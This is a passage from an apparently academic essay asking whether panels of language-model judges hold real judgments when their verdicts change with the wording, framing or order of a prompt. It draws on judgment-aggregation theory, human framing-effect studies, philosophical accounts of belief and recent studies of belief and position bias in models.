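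A more limited kind of invariance requires giving up less. Cariani and colleagues suggest adopting whole opinions only within a group of related propositions. The verdict would then be invariant under changes of frame inside each group. In *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation*, Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic (2016) study a condition that would suit this approach. A rule that meets it can decide logically unrelated groups of issues separately and combine the results. Only some existing rules meet the condition. If each criterion forms a group by itself, the approach reduces to voting criterion by criterion, so dividing a rubric into groups requires much the same kind of choice as dividing it into criteria.

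If the criteria are joined only by "and", the panel could adopt a unanimity rule, under which it passes a criterion only when every judge does. An answer then passes overall exactly when no judge finds a fault, however the evaluator splits the rubric. In the two-paragraph example, the answer fails under both versions. This rule treats the judges equally and always produces a verdict, but it isn't invariant under every translation. It is also harsh. If three judges each independently fail 10% of acceptable answers, the panel fails about 27% of them.

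### Whether one frame is privileged

Frame dependence would matter much less if every issue had one correct frame. Whether one exists is a familiar question in the philosophy of science, where David Miller used changes of language to attack accounts of how close a false theory is to the truth. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy, and a forecaster predicts that it will be cold, rainy and windy. If the basic questions are whether it is hot, whether it is rainy and whether it is windy, the forecast makes one mistake. But if they are whether it is hot, whether "hot" and "rainy" are both true or both false, and whether "hot" and "windy" are both true or both false, the same forecast makes three.

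The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two live replies to Miller. The first is that some descriptions follow the real divisions in nature, so we should count mistakes in those terms. Closeness to the truth is then very hard to estimate without evidence about which divisions are real. The second reply denies that the two sets of sentences express the same propositions. This avoids the contradiction, but people who use different descriptions may then be unable to compare their theories. For panels, it would mean that changing the frame always changes the question, so a verdict that changes with the frame is never inconsistent. That seems too lenient when the evaluator has defined one set of criteria in terms of the other.

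Cariani and colleagues see no reason to expect every decision to have a natural set of basic propositions. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) makes the related point that one can't always divide a set of issues into premises and conclusions. But a privileged frame is more plausible for a rubric than for Bonn and Berlin. Accuracy and completeness are each a reason to accept an answer, whereas nobody wants an answer merely because it is either both accurate and complete or neither. In the Bonn and Berlin case, people could want to keep the parliament and the government in one city for its own sake.

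The judges' competence can also favour one frame. In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz compare premise-based voting with a direct vote on the conclusion, assuming that the premises are independent and that every voter is equally good at judging each one. Suppose three judges each have a 70% chance of being right about accuracy and, independently, a 70% chance of being right about completeness. Their formulas then give the premise-based panel a 61% chance of reaching the right conclusion without a mistake on either premise, compared with 49% for the direct vote. Each judge would be right only 58% of the time about whether accuracy and completeness are both present or both absent, because a judge gets this right only by being right about both or wrong about both. This is a good reason not to use that proposition as a premise.

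This argument supports whichever frame produces fewer errors, and that may vary from case to case. If only a fifth of answers are accurate and a fifth are complete, the same judges reach the right conclusion 93% of the time by voting on it directly and 90% of the time by voting on the premises, counting correct conclusions reached by mistake. The argument also gives no reason to prefer either version of the two-paragraph rubric unless the evaluator measures how well the judges do on each.

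Intuition is also an unreliable guide to whether a group should vote on the parts or the whole. In *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, Bonnefon (2009) showed 260 people the votes of seven evaluators on an employee. Four evaluators called the employee competent and four called him motivated, but only two said both. Asked whether the employee was competent and motivated, 61% of participants followed the separate majorities. Only 45% did when the same table had "incompetent" and "unmotivated" in place of the positive words. Another experiment, with 244 people and "or" instead of "and", also found a shift. Everyone saw the positive version first, so the order may have contributed. The two versions also aren't equivalent, since they report opposite opinions in the same pattern. Bonnefon suggests that the wording changed which kind of mistake people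 wanted to avoid. That can be a sensible reason to choose a procedure, but an evaluator should decide how bad each kind of mistake would be before seeing the votes.

Someone outside the panel often chooses the frame. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) uses 75 sub-criteria across three datasets. Of these, 34 are unchanged official categories from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and an editor model produced the rest by splitting rubrics. According to the paper's title, clarifying the rubrics afterwards made judges agree more with one another but not with humans, so agreement among the judges isn't good evidence that the editor found the right frame. Different rubrics may also set different standards, which is separate from framing. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), judges passed 95.8% of correct reports under six hand-written checks but only 4.2% under twelve generated ones. The two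 lists weren't logically equivalent, so a panel that changed its verdict between them would not violate translation invariance.

A panel can therefore have judgments even if its verdict would change under some possible decision frame. Otherwise, hardly any equal-handed committee that answers several linked questions could have them. A panel's verdict can reasonably count as a judgment by the standard of a particular rubric if the evaluator has good reasons for that rubric and chose it in advance. But when the same individual opinions produce opposite verdicts under two equally defensible rubrics, as in the two-paragraph example, it is much harder to maintain that the panel has judged whether the answer is acceptable.

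## Whether framing effects show that people lack beliefs

People also change their answers when someone rewords a question, but we don't usually conclude that they have no opinions. A panel of language models may likewise have judgments even if its answers change with the wording. How strongly the comparison supports this depends on why people's answers change and on what else we know about them.

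### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most (72%) chose the sure option. Another 155 students read about the same programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under the sure option, 400 people would die. The gamble had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble.

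In prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, people see outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life gained or lost matters a little less than the one before. Suppose the value of saving x lives is x^0.88. Kühberger (2023) reports in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* that the two later estimated this exponent. With it, saving 200 lives is worth about 106, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so the sure option looks better. Applied to deaths, the same curve gives 400 certain deaths a weight of 195 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths a weight of 186, so the gamble looks less bad.

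The effect replicates well, although it is usually smaller than in 1981. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, found it among Princeton students, and *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences* reports it in an international survey conducted during the pandemic. The table shows how many people chose the sure option under each description.

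| Study | Lives saved | Deaths | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 72% | 22% | 50 |
| LeBoeuf and Shafir, separate groups | 72% | 32% | 40 |
| Meta-analysis of over 40 studies, reported by Kühberger | 63% | 41% | 22 |
| COVIDiSTRESS survey | 66% | 37% | 30 |

Kühberger also describes a large study by DeKay and colleagues that varied the subject matter, the numbers, the probabilities and the order of the options. The gap averaged about 26 points and persisted under almost all of these variations.

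### Whether any one person flips

Nobody in the 1981 experiment read both versions, but the results can be used to estimate how many people would have answered them differently. Suppose the two groups were alike and each person has a definite response to each version. Let b be the share who would take the sure option for lives saved and the gamble for deaths, and c the share who would do the reverse. Everyone else would choose the same option in both versions, so b − c is the difference in how many took the sure option, 0.72 − 0.22 = 0.50. At least half of the students would then have given different answers to the two versions, and the share could be as high as 94%.

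A footnote in the same paper reports some evidence about individuals. Tversky and Kahneman asked 205 people about two games. In one, the player had a 25% chance of reaching a second stage and had to decide beforehand whether to take $30 there or an 80% chance of $45. In the other, the player chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. The prizes and overall chances were the same in both games, yet 104 of the 205 chose the $30 option in one game and the $45 option in the other. Of these, 83 chose $30 in the two-stage game, where it seemed certain, and 21 did the reverse. Purely random answers would be very unlikely to produce such an uneven split.

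LeBoeuf and Shafir also gave nearly 300 students both versions of the disease problem, about 50 minutes apart, with other tasks in between. This time 72% chose the same option twice. Three quarters of the rest, or about 21% of all the students, changed in the predicted direction.

The students' first answers suggest that people are less stable than this. Only 25% of those who first read about lives saved chose the gamble, compared with 57% of those who first read about deaths. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 32% would have shown the predicted change if they had read each version without having seen the other. Only 21% did, so at least a tenth of the students seem to have stuck to an answer that the other version would have reversed. The samples are small enough for chance to account for some of this. Students who enjoyed effortful thinking were more often consistent than the rest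 (79% to 65%), but the wording influenced their first answers just as much.

An evaluator who shows a judge model both orders in one conversation could make the same mistake, because the model can match its earlier answer, which would look like framing invariance. Running each order in a separate conversation avoids this problem.

### Irrationality and the ascription of belief

Davidson thinks a believer has to be largely coherent because of how we interpret one another. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), he considers someone trying to understand an unknown language from scratch. The interpreter has to work out what the speakers mean and what they believe at the same time, and can do so only by assuming that most of their beliefs are true and consistent, which philosophers call the principle of charity. If no interpretation of the speakers' behaviour satisfies this principle, Davidson sees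 no reason to credit them with beliefs. Dennett reaches a similar conclusion because his intentional stance predicts what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent, and this fails if the system rarely does what a rational agent would do.

The philosopher Stephen Stich objected that we ascribe beliefs to irrational people all the time. In one of his examples, a boy sells a glass of lemonade for 12 cents, takes a quarter and gives back 11 cents. We would ordinarily say that he thinks he has given the right change. Dennett replied that exactly what the boy believes is less clear than it seems, since he might be wrong about the price, the subtraction or the value of the coins. But this uncertainty is about which beliefs he has, and it would be very odd to conclude that he has none about money.

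Christopher Cherniak explains in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) why the standard has to be modest. Using a truth table to check a set of beliefs for consistency takes 2ⁿ lines for n independent propositions. Cherniak calculated that even an impossibly fast computer, running since the beginning of the universe, could check only about 138 propositions this way. He therefore requires a believer to make some, but not all, of the appropriate inferences.

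Another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems supports Cherniak. They asked 150 people to choose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000, and at the same time between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of these people, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. When 86 other people saw the combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one. The best explanation of the mistake is that people wanted more money but didn't add up the options. Explaining it this way means ascribing a desire and several beliefs to them.

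This debate suggests tolerating a fair number of flips when a prompt is reworded, as long as the panel's other verdicts make sense as judgments about the answers. The same goes for flips when the answers are reordered, but Cherniak's excuse fits these less well. Seeing that two answers have changed places takes almost no inference, whereas seeing that two long prompts ask for the same thing can take real work. However, a panel that starts afresh on every run sees only one version at a time, like the separate groups in 1981, so we can't fault it for overlooking the contradiction.

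### Opinions that people form as they answer

Some political scientists and psychologists go further and conclude that people often had no opinion before they were asked. Philip Converse (1964) examined interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On one issue, the role of government in housing and electric power, answers from 1956 predicted those from 1960 about as well as they predicted those from 1958. This pattern fits a population in which a minority has fixed opinions and everyone else answers as if tossing a coin, because the correlation then equals the minority's share of the population however long the gap. Converse called these random answers non-attitudes. If opinions had instead drifted steadily, the correlation would have weakened over time, so a correlation of 0.3 over two years would have fallen to about 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, over four.

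John Zaller and Stanley Feldman (1992) offered a more charitable account, in which most people have many considerations for and against a policy and answer according to whichever come to mind. Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) makes a similar claim about choices in general, that people often work out a preference when asked for it rather than recall one they already had. Query theory is one proposal about how this happens. As Leong (2017) describes it, people who read that beef is "75% lean" look first for points in its favour, and so recall more of them than people who read "25% fat".

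Larry Bartels applied these findings to democracy in *Democracy with Attitudes* (2003). Far more Americans say that the government spends too little on "assistance to the poor" than say so about "welfare". Bartels accepts that people have attitudes, but he doubts that these amount to the definite preferences that many theories of democracy require. If the majority changes with the wording, a government that wants to follow the people's preference has no single preference to follow. Much the same problem arises when a developer announces that a panel prefers one model to another after asking the question in only one wording.

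People can hold an opinion even if they only work it out when asked. Someone who has never compared 4,317 with 4,299 has to work out which is larger, but we would still say they believed all along that it was 4,317, because they would give that answer however anyone asked. A judge model also works out every verdict when asked, and that alone is no reason to deny that it has a judgment. Whether it has one depends on whether the same process would give the same verdict if the question were presented differently.

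Framing effects are also too regular to reflect non-attitudes in Converse's sense. In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe (2025) notes that researchers once took framing as part of the evidence that trivial cues easily change people's judgments. Much of the other evidence has collapsed. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014) repeated 13 experiments with 6,344 people and found that exposure to a flag didn't make people more conservative and exposure to money didn't make them more supportive of the social system. The framing effect replicated easily. Knobe suggests that people have several stable intuitions that contradict one another. He has the intuitions that the sure option is right when outcomes are described as lives saved, that the gamble is right when they are described as deaths, and that the right answer can't differ between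 the two descriptions. All three persist even while he thinks about the conflict. Gold and List's model of framing expresses this kind of conflict in formal logic.

A panel that changes its verdict with the wording could be like Knobe or like Converse's coin-tossers. We can tell which by checking whether a given kind of wording moves it in the same direction every time. This test isn't enough for order effects, because a panel that always picks the first answer would pass even though its choices have nothing to do with the content of the answers. Knobe's intuitions, by contrast, each respond to something in the problem, such as the certainty of saving 200 people.

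### Whether the presentations are equivalent

All of this assumes that the two versions of the disease problem are the same problem. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, argue that researchers have tested for the wrong kind of equivalence. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each entails the other. They are *information* equivalent only if a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. Speakers don't choose their words at random, so a listener can learn different things from logically equivalent descriptions.

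*Framing Effects*, by Sher and McKenzie, notes that people are more likely to describe a research team by its success rate if the team is generally impressive than if it is a poor team with the same record. Suppose that half of all teams are impressive, and that speakers mention the success rate for 80% of impressive teams and 40% of the others, and otherwise mention the failure rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the team is impressive is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or about 67%, for a listener who hears the success rate, and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25%, for one who hears the failure rate. It is then rational to give more money to the team whose success rate was mentioned. Sher and McKenzie conclude that only information-equivalent descriptions have to lead to the same decision. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to beef, where "75% lean" implies that beef is typically less lean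 than that.

This is convincing for beef and research teams, but Sher and McKenzie call it an open question whether it works for risky choices like the disease problem. A related suggestion by the psychologist David Mandel may work better there. The gamble states the outcome for all 600 people, while "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and Mandel has argued that many people read it as "at least 200". On that reading, the sure option is better than the gamble on average, and "at least 400 will die" is worse than the gamble, so the usual choices are consistent. Kühberger reports that the effect disappears when researchers complete the sure option, for instance by writing that 200 people will be saved and 400 will die. That result also fits other explanations, because the completed sentence mentions both gains and losses.

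At least some framing effects probably don't depend on what a speaker's words suggest. Kühberger describes an experiment by Marsh and Kacelnik in which starlings learned to expect either one food pellet or seven, then chose between four pellets for certain and an even chance of two or six. The birds showed an effect like the human one, even though the options weren't described to them in words.

Information leakage is often a good defence of a panel that reverses its judgment when the evaluator rewords the prompt. A judge may take "Which answer is worse?" as a hint that both are poor, and "Is A *really* better?" as a hint that A isn't. Such prompts arguably don't belong in the set of equivalent presentations.

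Order is different because most evaluators shuffle the answers. Kühberger, following Sher and McKenzie, says that descriptions of a single proportion are fully equivalent only when the choice between them is random. Shuffling makes the order random in this way, but the judge may have no information about the shuffle. Suppose it has learned from ordinary text that writers put the better of two items first 60% of the time, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of the first slot. If the content of the answers favours A by 1.2 to 1, the combined odds for A are 1.8 to 1 when A comes first and 0.8 to 1 when it comes second, so the judge should choose A in the first case and B in the second.

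With those numbers, this defence excuses flips only on pairs where the content favours one answer by less than 1.5 to 1. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, Gemma 2 flipped so often that it would have had to treat order as better evidence than the answers' content on most pairs for the defence to hold. If an evaluator states in the prompt that the order is random and the verdicts still flip, the judge is not drawing a sensible inference from order.

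### Different frames, different reasons

José Luis Bermúdez (2022) defends some framing effects even when the chooser knows that the descriptions refer to the same act. In his example, taken from Greek tragedy, Agamemnon has to decide whether to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. He can see the act as following Artemis's will or as murdering his daughter. He knows it is one act, but each description brings out a different reason, and Bermúdez thinks it can be rational to value the act differently under each.

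Kühberger doubts that this extends to ordinary framing experiments. It is hard to see what reason someone could have to prefer a project with a 70% chance of success to the same project with a 30% chance of failure. Some of Bermúdez's commentators also described his cases in terms of incomplete preferences, which seems to me the more natural description of Agamemnon. He has strong reasons on both sides and no settled ranking of them. An evaluator who describes him this way would ascribe many beliefs to him but no overall judgment about what to do.

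Rewording a prompt can emphasize different reasons, as Agamemnon's descriptions do. When asked about the same two answers, "Which answer would help a worried patient more?" emphasizes kindness, while "Which answer would a physician sign?" emphasizes accuracy. A panel that changes its verdict between these questions may be responding to good reasons each time. Swapping the order of the answers brings out no new reason for either, so Bermúdez's defence doesn't apply to a panel that changes its verdict when they are swapped.

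### Believing only one of two equivalent propositions

In *I wasn't thinking about that!*, Franz Berto and Aybüke Özgün (2026) define framing as believing only one of two necessarily equivalent propositions. This can't happen on the common view that a proposition is the set of possible situations in which it is true, because equivalent propositions are true in the same situations and are therefore the same proposition. Berto and Özgün also distinguish propositions by what they are about.

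They connect this to a standard distinction in psychology between working memory, which contains what someone is thinking about now, and long-term memory. A person can believe P without believing its equivalent Q because the topic of P is active in working memory and the topic of Q is not. Someone reading about lives saved may not be thinking about deaths. If so, the person has a real belief about the programme and has only failed to extend it to an equivalent proposition.

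If the account is right, a framing effect should fade once both topics are active. The experiments that mention both the 200 saved and the 400 dead fit this prediction, but Knobe's experience doesn't, since he still feels the pull of each version with both in mind. Failing to believe Q is also different from believing its opposite. An inactive topic could explain why someone has no view about the deaths, but most people in the second group had a definite preference for the gamble. To explain that preference, a defender of the account would have to add that an active topic also changes which reasons a person weighs.

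The idea applies quite well to a panel that reverses its judgments when the wording changes, if we compare the prompt to working memory and what a model learned in training to long-term memory. A prompt that mentions sources may activate a topic that a shorter prompt does not. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that mentioning every relevant criterion in every version of the prompt should reduce the reversals.

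Distinguishing equivalent propositions by topic does not explain order effects. The two prompts contain the same question and the same two answers in a different order, so the topics and the proposition are the same. A panel that returns A in one order and B in the other has accepted "A is better than B" and then rejected it, so no finer distinction between equivalent propositions can reconcile the two verdicts.

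### Divided and in-between belief

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis described an inconsistency in his own beliefs. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained this by saying that his beliefs came in fragments. He relied on each fragment in some situations, and each was consistent, but none contained all three beliefs. Once he put the three beliefs together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly north-east to south-west.

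Later philosophers developed the idea. Andy Egan argues that a divided mind can be an advantage for creatures with unreliable sources of belief, because a mistake in one fragment doesn't spread to the rest. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe a person's beliefs by listing which information is available for which task. For example, many people can't think of an English word that ends in "mt", but agree immediately that "dreamt" does. The question of whether they know that such a word exists has no simple answer, but we can easily say what they can do with the information.

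One can attribute any set of contradictory answers to several consistent fragments by adding a fragment for each answer. So a fragment explains something only if it accounts for more than one output, as Lewis's belief about the railway presumably did each time he gave directions. By that test, wording could well fragment a panel. If prompts that mention patients make the panel favour caution across hundreds of pairs, and prompts that mention experts make it favour detail, two fragments would summarise much of its behaviour.

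Positing one fragment of belief for when answer A comes first and another for when B comes first would usually summarise very little. If the two fragments differ only in picking whichever answer comes first, the single rule "pick the first answer" predicts the same verdicts more simply. Lewis's fragments also changed when they were brought together. An ordinary panel has no step that compares the verdicts from the two orders, so a contradiction between them can last indefinitely.

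Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *In-Between Believing* (2001) that whether someone believes something doesn't always have a yes-or-no answer. On his view, believing something means having enough of the dispositions we associate with believing it, such as saying it, acting on it and being surprised if it turns out false. Someone slowly forgetting a college acquaintance's surname spends years able to recognise the name but not recall it. During that time, it is neither quite right nor quite wrong to say that they believe the acquaintance has that name, and Schwitzgebel thinks there is no further fact to discover. A person who prefers the sure option only when the outcomes are described as lives saved could be in between in the same way.

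This view fits a panel that returns A under most wordings and B under a few. Such a panel has most of the dispositions of something that judges A better. An evaluator has to either publish a winner or not, but can publish one while admitting that the panel's opinion is mixed, just as people act on a name they only half remember. The need to decide is therefore no reason to think that the view avoids the question.

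A more serious difficulty is that counting dispositions can overstate how close a panel is to holding a judgment. A panel that always picks the first answer will pick A in half of all runs when the order is random, so it gives half of the verdicts we would expect from a panel that judges A better. But it would pick a page of gibberish just as often, so it isn't halfway to judging A better. Schwitzgebel can avoid this result by also counting dispositions to respond to changes in the answers, which this panel lacks.

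### What our charity towards people rests on

None of these accounts implies that the students in 1981 had no beliefs. They understood the story, knew that 600 is more than 200, and thought it was bad for people to die, and we explain their odd choices by appealing to those attitudes. Framing effects call into question only whether a student who would choose differently in the two versions had any preference between the programmes themselves. The evidence is against such a preference, even if the student's other opinions were sensible.

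The stability of people's lives supports the claim that they have beliefs in general, but it can't show that they have a settled opinion on a question where their answers conflict. On that question, a student whose choice changes with the framing is in a similar position to a panel whose choice does. If we had only the student's answers to two questionnaires, we would have no more reason to ascribe a preference between the programmes to the student than to the panel.

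The student has a further advantage, since people can often repair an inconsistency. In *Hempel on Explaining Action* (1976), Davidson recalls an experiment in which he asked people to make the same pairwise choices repeatedly over several sessions. Their choices grew more consistent, although he gave them no rewards along the way that could have taught them consistency. He took this as a sign of underlying values that the choices gradually came to express. A panel that retains nothing between runs can't improve in this way when the evaluator repeats the question.

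Still, a panel that flips on hard pairs may be stable on easy ones. Strong judge models flip much less when one answer is clearly better, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the study by Feng and colleagues. If a panel had a similar record, we would have some reason to interpret it charitably, because its verdicts on easy pairs would be grounds for thinking that it responds to quality and that the hard pairs are simply close. We would have no such reason if it flipped as often on easy pairs as on hard ones.

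Charity in interpreting a panel also has to rest on the panel's own answers, not its members'. Each member may have many stable answers on other topics, which supports ascribing beliefs to that member. The panel's own background consists only of the verdicts that its voting rule has returned, so a panel of three well-informed models that has voted on a single pair has almost none. Suppose its verdict flips when the order of the answers is reversed. An evaluator who wants to treat this as a lapse by something that otherwise judges has to put more questions to the panel first, such as whether answer B contains an error and whether the error matters. If those verdicts hold in both orders while the overall verdict flips, the panel looks much like a person torn between two considerations. If they flip as well, the comparison with people gives no reason to think that the panel has a judgment about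 either answer.

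## How to test whether one judgment lies behind many answers

Asking a panel more questions helps only if the evaluator knows which patterns of answers would be evidence of a judgment. Philosophers and computer scientists have worked on this problem for single language models, and evaluators could adapt one of their methods to panels.

### Four standards for belief in a model

Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for a state inside a language model to count as a belief. Accuracy requires the state to be correct about things the model should have learned, such as settled facts that appear often in its training text. Coherence requires the beliefs researchers read from the state to be consistent with one another. Uniformity requires the same method of reading the state to work across subjects, from cities to arithmetic. Use requires the model to rely on the state when it produces text,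 which researchers can check by altering the state and seeing whether the answers get worse.

Coherence applies to rewording because two sentences can describe the same state of affairs. A model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should also believe the dog is to the left of the cup. Herrmann and Levinstein also ask for the same answer to "Paris is in France and Proust was French" when its two halves are swapped, which is close to asking for the same verdict when two answers are swapped. They argue that without such coherence, we couldn't understand the model as viewing the world in roughly one way.

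The measuring method can also cause a failure of coherence. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones. The probes did well at first, but their accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had probably learned some feature that coincided with truth in the original sentences, so their failure doesn't show that the model had no view about Paris. Similarly, a verdict that changes between framings might be a poor measurement of a steadier judgment.

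### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) look for a steadier state in models' behavior rather than in their activations. They treat each answer as a noisy reading of a hidden degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1. If a model has such a belief, an observer who infers z from some of its answers should be able to predict the others.

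In one study, nine models were given 500 cases in each of three domains. They assessed whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and whether one condition of a social science experiment would produce a higher average than another. For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts. One asked for a probability, two asked for a choice among five levels of likelihood, and thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

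Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. In one set, the first prompt was an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. The second was a bet that gained 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. In the third, missing a case was 4 times as bad as screening a healthy patient. Someone who maximises the expected result should say yes to all three whenever the probability is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. The other three sets used 2, 9 and 19 in place of 4, which gave thresholds of 33.3%, 10% and 5%.

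Smolin and Wilder describe each decision with the equation

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β logit(z),

where a = 1 means that the model takes the action and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). They require β to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(z) = −α/β, and the value of z at that point is its implied decision threshold. If α = 2.77 and β = 2, for example, the threshold is 20%. The model then acts about 75% of the time when z is 30% and about 16% of the time when z is 10%. With β = 10 and the same threshold, those figures would be over 99% and under 1%. The weaker models in the study had shallow, noisy curves, while the strongest came close to a sharp threshold.

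The equation's simple form matters because a single number can encode any set of answers if the decoding rule is complicated enough. Smolin and Wilder estimate α and β for each prompt from one group of cases. For a new case, they infer z from the answers to some prompts and predict the rest without adjusting the equation.

For highly capable models, these predictions ranked cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. This held both for predicting decisions from stated probabilities and for predicting stated probabilities from decisions. Scores were much lower for weaker models. Giving each case a second hidden number made almost no difference, though it should have helped if different prompts had led a model to draw on separate considerations.

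In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder predicted answers to a kind of prompt that the equation had never been fitted to. They estimated one shared α and β from two of the three framings, such as probability thresholds and costs, and used them to predict decisions in the third, such as bets. To do this, they replaced logit(z) with logit(z) − logit(τ), where τ is the threshold that the prompt implies. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases almost perfectly and explained about 60 to 80% of the variation, even when the domain was also new. For the weaker models, the predictions were significantly worse than when the equation had been fitted to examples of the same framing, so knowing how each framing affected their answers made those answers easier to predict.

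A single question may be enough to measure the belief of a strong model. In the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) takes this shortcut by asking for a probability five times in separate contexts, averaging the replies, and comparing the average with the model's decisions in several framings. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the shortcut works less well for weak models, whose stated probabilities were poorer summaries of their other answers.

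### Flips that one belief can explain

Smolin and Wilder found that framing effects were largely absent in the strongest models they tested. GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions implied thresholds close to those in its instructions, whichever framing the prompt used. In weaker models, the threshold shifted with the framing and was often higher for a bet than for an equivalent choice described another way.

A model's answer can flip because its threshold shifts, even if its belief doesn't change. Suppose a model screens patients when z is above 20% but accepts the equivalent bet only when z is above 35%. If z is 30%, the model will screen the patient and refuse the bet. It will say yes to both at 60% and no to both at 5%. Its answers differ only when z is between the two thresholds, so one belief per patient explains all the flips. Smolin and Wilder add that caution about betting might justify the higher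 threshold.

Position flips can have the same explanation. A judge that treats first place as evidence of quality can still have one steady belief about the probability, z, that a given answer is better in content. If being first multiplies an answer's odds by 3, for example, the judge's more likely choice changes with the order only when z is between 25% and 75%. Such a judge would flip on close pairs but not on clear ones, which fits Gemini 2.5 Pro's record.

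A different pattern of flips would rule out a single belief. Suppose a model screens patient 1 but not patient 2, then accepts the bet on patient 2 but not the one on patient 1. The screening decisions require z to be higher for patient 1, and the bets require it to be higher for patient 2, so no choice of thresholds can reconcile them. One such reversal could be noise, but if reversals were common, an observer who inferred z from the screening decisions would predict the bets badly.

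Smolin and Wilder's results can't show whether position flips fit the first pattern. Their kidney disease prompts always list acting before not acting, so a bias towards the first option would lower every threshold slightly and go unnoticed. To test for order effects, an evaluator has to vary the order of the options and record it.

Shuffling the order of the options without recording it can hide the effect of position on a model's answers. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered a small Qwen model a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time, yet the model chose the larger one 47 to 53% of the time. Someone who saw only those totals might infer a degree of belief near one half,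 but Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the choices followed position and did not reflect uncertainty. Without a deadline, the same model's preference stayed stable when the options swapped places, so evidence of a judgment on one question doesn't automatically carry over to a similar one.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, separate position bias from preference by estimating both at once. They had 20 language models choose between pairs of tasks and then carry out the task they chose. Their statistical model gives each task a strength and each language model a constant bias towards the first or second position. Several language models had large biases, but preferences were still visible after accounting for them, and circular preferences were rarer in more capable models. The method assumes that a language model's position bias is the same for every pair,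 which apparently wasn't true of GPT-5-nano in the legal disputes.

Many models also seem to be much less steady than the best ones in Smolin and Wilder's study. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters on questions about law, medicine, finance and robotics, and found that a model could have strong average accuracy but almost no robustness to combinations of framings. Some of its framings presuppose something false, so they are not all harmless rewordings. But it is still hard to credit a model with a settled belief if it accepts a false presupposition in one version of a question and gives the right answer in another.

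Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs, and that whatever plays the role of belief in a model may work quite differently from belief in people. Their study also covers only one-off decisions about yes-or-no questions. A patient either has kidney disease or doesn't, but there may be no fact about which of two essays is better. For essays, z would measure how strongly the judge favours one of them. Predicting that preference well would be evidence that the judge's opinion is steady, but not that it is accurate.

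### A test for panels

Nobody seems to have published this test for a panel's verdicts. The closest study is by Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, who estimate how far to trust a panel's majority vote on a particular item. They used between 5 and 17 judges per benchmark. On two of the five benchmarks, they presented each pair in both orders under three versions of the scoring instructions. They then modelled the probability that judge j chooses A on item i in condition c as

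logit(p) = aⱼqᵢ + bⱼ + δ_c + κⱼ_c + noise.

Here qᵢ is the preference about item i that all the judges share, aⱼ is how strongly judge j responds to it, and bⱼ is the judge's tendency to favour one answer regardless of that preference. A change of condition shifts every judge by δ_c and judge j by a further κⱼ_c.

Ba and colleagues combined the model's estimates into a risk score that identified wrong verdicts better than simpler measures of disagreement. On average, 14.7% of verdicts in the lowest-risk half were wrong, compared with 17.4% when the best simpler measure was used to select the half. One unanimous verdict was wrong, and its estimated sensitivity to presentation was higher than that of nearly every item they compared it with. That sensitivity is a prediction from the fitted equation, not a count of actual flips.

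Ba and colleagues leave out one judge's answers and test whether the other judges' answers predict them. They don't test whether a preference inferred from some presentations predicts the panel's verdict in others. The equation also gives all judges the same qᵢ, so it assumes the shared preference that a test for group judgment would have to look for.

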